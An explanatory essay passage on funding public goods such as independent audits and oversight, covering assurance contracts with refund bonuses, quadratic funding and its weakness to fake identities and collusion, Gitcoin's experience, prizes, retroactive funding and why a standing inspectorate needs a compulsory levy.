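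A fundraiser could therefore pay for early bonuses out of a markup on successful projects. Even with the early bonus, a third of the projects in the experiment failed, although all of them were worth far more than they cost. Because the experiment included no bad projects, it does not show whether bonuses would help those get money too. In theory, bonuses might instead steer money away from bad projects. *Signaling Quality* argues that organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it, and reports experimental support.

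In a newer experiment, the same three economists tested a case where not everyone has to agree. Owners decided whether to sell their assets for a joint project, and those who held out could earn more if enough others sold. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that, by the second half of the sessions, refund bonuses had raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often the project went ahead. This fits the eight-out-of-ten example, in which a bonus makes success much more likely but far from certain.

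Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One blogger promised to review a book if at least ten people sent money, and to pay them a bonus if fewer did. Nine people sent money, and each made a $5 profit.

### Quadratic funding

An assurance contract needs an organiser who already knows which project to propose. Quadratic funding is for a sponsor who has money but does not know which projects people value. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

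F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ is the first person's gift and F is the project's total funding. The sponsor pays the difference between F and the gifts.

| Gifts | Total given | Project receives | Sponsor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people give $1 each | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| One person gives $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| One person poses as 100 people and gives $1 as each | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

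The rule looks arbitrary, but it follows from Samuelson's condition. Under quadratic funding, another dollar from a donor raises the project's funding by the sum of all the square roots divided by the square root of her own gift. When everyone else gives a lot and she gives a little, her dollar brings in many more. She keeps giving until

her benefit from one more dollar of funding = √(her gift) ÷ (sum of everyone's square roots)

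The right-hand sides add up to 1 across all donors, so the donors' combined benefit from the last dollar is one dollar, as Samuelson's condition requires.

If ten stakeholders each value a supply G of oversight at 10 × ln G and a unit costs 1, the best supply is 100 units. On their own they would buy only 10 in total, as in the earlier example about large stakeholders. Under quadratic funding, each gives 1. The square roots of their contributions add up to 10, and the project receives the square of that sum, 100, of which the sponsor pays 90. If one stakeholder gave slightly more, the project would receive ten times the extra amount, but each extra unit is worth only 0.1 to her, so she would just break even.

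Someone still has to supply the 90. If the money comes from taxes, and people consider how their gifts affect their tax bills, the public good can be underfunded. A philanthropist avoids that problem but has limited money. Quadratic funding therefore leaves a free-rider problem in filling the matching fund.

The proof also assumes that people are selfish. Suppose each of the ten stakeholders counts half of the others' benefit as if it were her own. With ordinary giving, this would raise the supply from 10 units to 55, much closer to the best level of 100. Under quadratic funding, it would raise the supply from 100 units to 550, because the matching formula still assumes that each stakeholder ignores the others' benefit. If the matching fund is fixed, a project with kind or well-organised supporters takes money from other projects.

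False identities are a more direct threat. Buterin and colleagues consider a sponsor who pays a tenth of what the formula gives. A fraudster who poses as 20 people and gives $1 under each name spends $20. The formula gives $400, so the project receives $40. If that money goes to her own bank account, she doubles what she spent. She profits whenever she uses more than ten identities.

Collusion between real people is harder to detect, but it has a free-rider problem. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project under the same sponsor. The project receives $1 million, which they split evenly, for a gain of $9,000 each. A member who secretly keeps her $1,000 reduces her share of the payout by only $199, so she ends up $801 better off. Strangers may therefore fail to keep such a scheme going, while a company that can give its staff orders and check their payments has less trouble.

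### What happened at Gitcoin

The best record of quadratic funding comes from Gitcoin, a platform that has used it to support open-source software and other public goods. Companies, charities and software foundations supplied the matching money, usually $50,000 to $200,000 per round. Managers vetted the projects, and Gitcoin scaled the formula's payments to fit the money available.

False identities became a serious problem. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that in the fourteenth round in 2022, the platform's fraud team flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors, more than a third, and estimated that its defences had kept $879,000 from being misdirected. Many of the people behind these accounts were probably "airdrop farming", donating in the hope that crypto projects would later give free tokens to active users. They may not have been trying to steal the matching money, but their donations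 still distorted who received it.

The same weakness affects voting rules that use square roots. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) simulated attacks on organisations whose members vote with crypto tokens. When votes grew with the square root of a member's tokens, an attacker who split tokens among many accounts could match the honest voters on the Uniswap exchange for about $75,000, roughly a four-thousandth of the cost when each token carried one vote. The simulation assumes that an attack would not draw out more honest voters, but higher turnout would hardly close so large a gap.

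Quadratic funding also had problems when donors were honest. For *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds. Six complained that quadratic funding rewarded the most popular projects too heavily, and several called it a "popularity contest". Donors had no time to read every proposal, so they gave to projects they had heard of, and a project could raise more money by marketing itself than by doing better work.

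Miller and colleagues designed a version of quadratic funding that pays more when a project's supporters come from different groups. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they gave to. The sponsor adds less for two donors who support exactly the same projects than for two who usually support different ones. This also weakens simple frauds, since fake accounts tend to give to the same projects. Of the 38 rounds after the new rule's introduction in late 2023, 32 used it or a blend of it and the original rule, and those 32 distributed around $4 million.

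All eight managers thought the new rule distributed money better, which is encouraging, but the sample is small and the interviewers had designed the rule. One manager pointed out that it also penalises people who independently conclude that the same projects are good. Half the managers worried that smaller matches gave people less reason to take part.

By Gitcoin's last grants programme, donors' own money was a small part of the total. Gitcoin reports that two quadratic rounds in that programme had $300,000 of matching money and $36,657 in gifts from about 1,286 donors, an average of less than $30 each. The donors mostly helped to decide how sponsors' money was spent. This is useful if sponsors lack local knowledge, but it raises little new money.

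Gitcoin closed its grants software business in May 2025 because its costs exceeded its revenue. MathildaDV (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 Budget Report* that the grants programme itself would end, and that a new initiative would run monthly campaigns for "d/acc", a movement that favours defensive technologies. Gitcoin's leaders had come to think that a general grants programme risked becoming irrelevant. Their decision shows that even a well-known voluntary funder may not last, though it is little evidence of whether the quadratic funding formula works.

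### Prizes and retroactive funding

A prize goes to whoever first meets a stated goal, so the sponsor does not have to choose the right team beforehand. Competitors bear the cost of failure, which favours those who can afford it, and several may spend money on duplicate work. The sponsor must also define success precisely enough to judge it.

Retroactive funding rewards work that has already proved useful, even if nobody had set it as a goal. It relies on judging past work, which is easier than predicting what will be useful. But people have to fund the work themselves and trust that a reward will follow, or find an investor willing to take that risk. Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, lets selected voters decide which past projects to reward. These voters cannot gain votes by opening extra accounts, but they can agree to support each other's favourite projects. *Evaluating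 Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) analyses a rule under which the number of votes a person gives a project is the square root of the credits she spends on it. A voter with 100 credits can give her favourite project 10 votes. If she and another voter with 100 credits each split their credits equally between their two favourites, each project gets about 14 votes.

Measuring what a project achieved is harder than counting votes. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* (dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues) reports that quadratic, retroactive and related schemes in the Ethereum community have distributed more than $150 million, and it lists measuring outcomes among the unsolved problems. Measurement would be even harder for audits that prevent disasters.

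### Matching the mechanism to the oversight

Assurance contracts suit a single report or tool that a known group needs. Suppose ten banks use the same lending model, and an independent audit would cost $1 million and be worth $150,000 to each bank. The banks are easy to identify, and each could sign a binding pledge of $100,000. A foundation could promise $10,000 to every bank that pledged if the total fell short of $1 million. The foundation would risk at most $90,000 to bring about the audit, since it would pay only if at least one bank didn't pledge.

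In practice, a bank that expects the audit to expose it would decline to pledge, and if all ten banks are needed, it has a veto. Lowering the threshold to eight removes the veto but brings back free-riding. Tabarrok mentions that if only those who pledge can use the good, pledging is the best choice however many people the organiser needs. The auditor could show the full report to the contributing banks three months before publishing it, which would give banks a private reason to pay but delay access for everyone else. The contract should also name the auditor and the questions before anyone pledges, or the banks will bargain for an easier audit.

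Assurance contracts also need a real funding threshold, below which the good has little value. A dike that is a foot too low is useless, for example, but an audit with half the budget might still find half the faults. Buterin and colleagues object that Tabarrok's result depends on a sudden jump in value at the threshold, and that if value rises smoothly, assurance contracts can leave a good badly underfunded. The contracts are therefore better suited to funding a dataset licence, or a tool that either works or doesn't, than to funding open-ended monitoring.

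Quadratic funding could help a foundation choose among many small investigations. If 500 residents gave $2 each to a study of lending in their town, the formula would award it $500,000, while a single gift of $1,000 would bring in nothing extra. The formula therefore favours the large, scattered groups that usually lose to lobbyists. But residents who have not noticed a harm will not give, and a bank could encourage thousands of employees to support a study more favourable to it. AI agents that can open accounts and write convincing appeals will probably make fraud and marketing cheaper. A foundation would need to verify identities, cap what any project can receive, and keep some money for important but obscure subjects.

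People already use some of these mechanisms for AI safety. Manifund, a platform that lists many AI safety projects, uses a plain assurance contract, in which donors' offers take effect only if a project reaches its minimum. Prizes have attracted more money. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offered $250,000 for new AI safety benchmarks. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which offered a first prize of $4 million for systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, and the teams agreed to publish their code. The organisers could judge the results objectively because they knew where the planted flaws were. It would be much harder to write rules for a prize for discovering that a child-welfare model predicts the wrong thing.

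None of these mechanisms suits a standing inspectorate, which needs money every year. Inspectors would leave if their jobs depended on the next round of pledges, many of which would probably come from the companies they inspect. Above all, an inspectorate needs the right to enter a bank and demand its records, which donors cannot grant. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok himself suggests that private contracts might pay for bridges, harbours and canals, but concedes that fleets and armies "may require different institutions". An inspectorate, like an army, needs legal authority as well as money, and a compulsory levy is a more dependable way to fund it than voluntary pledges.
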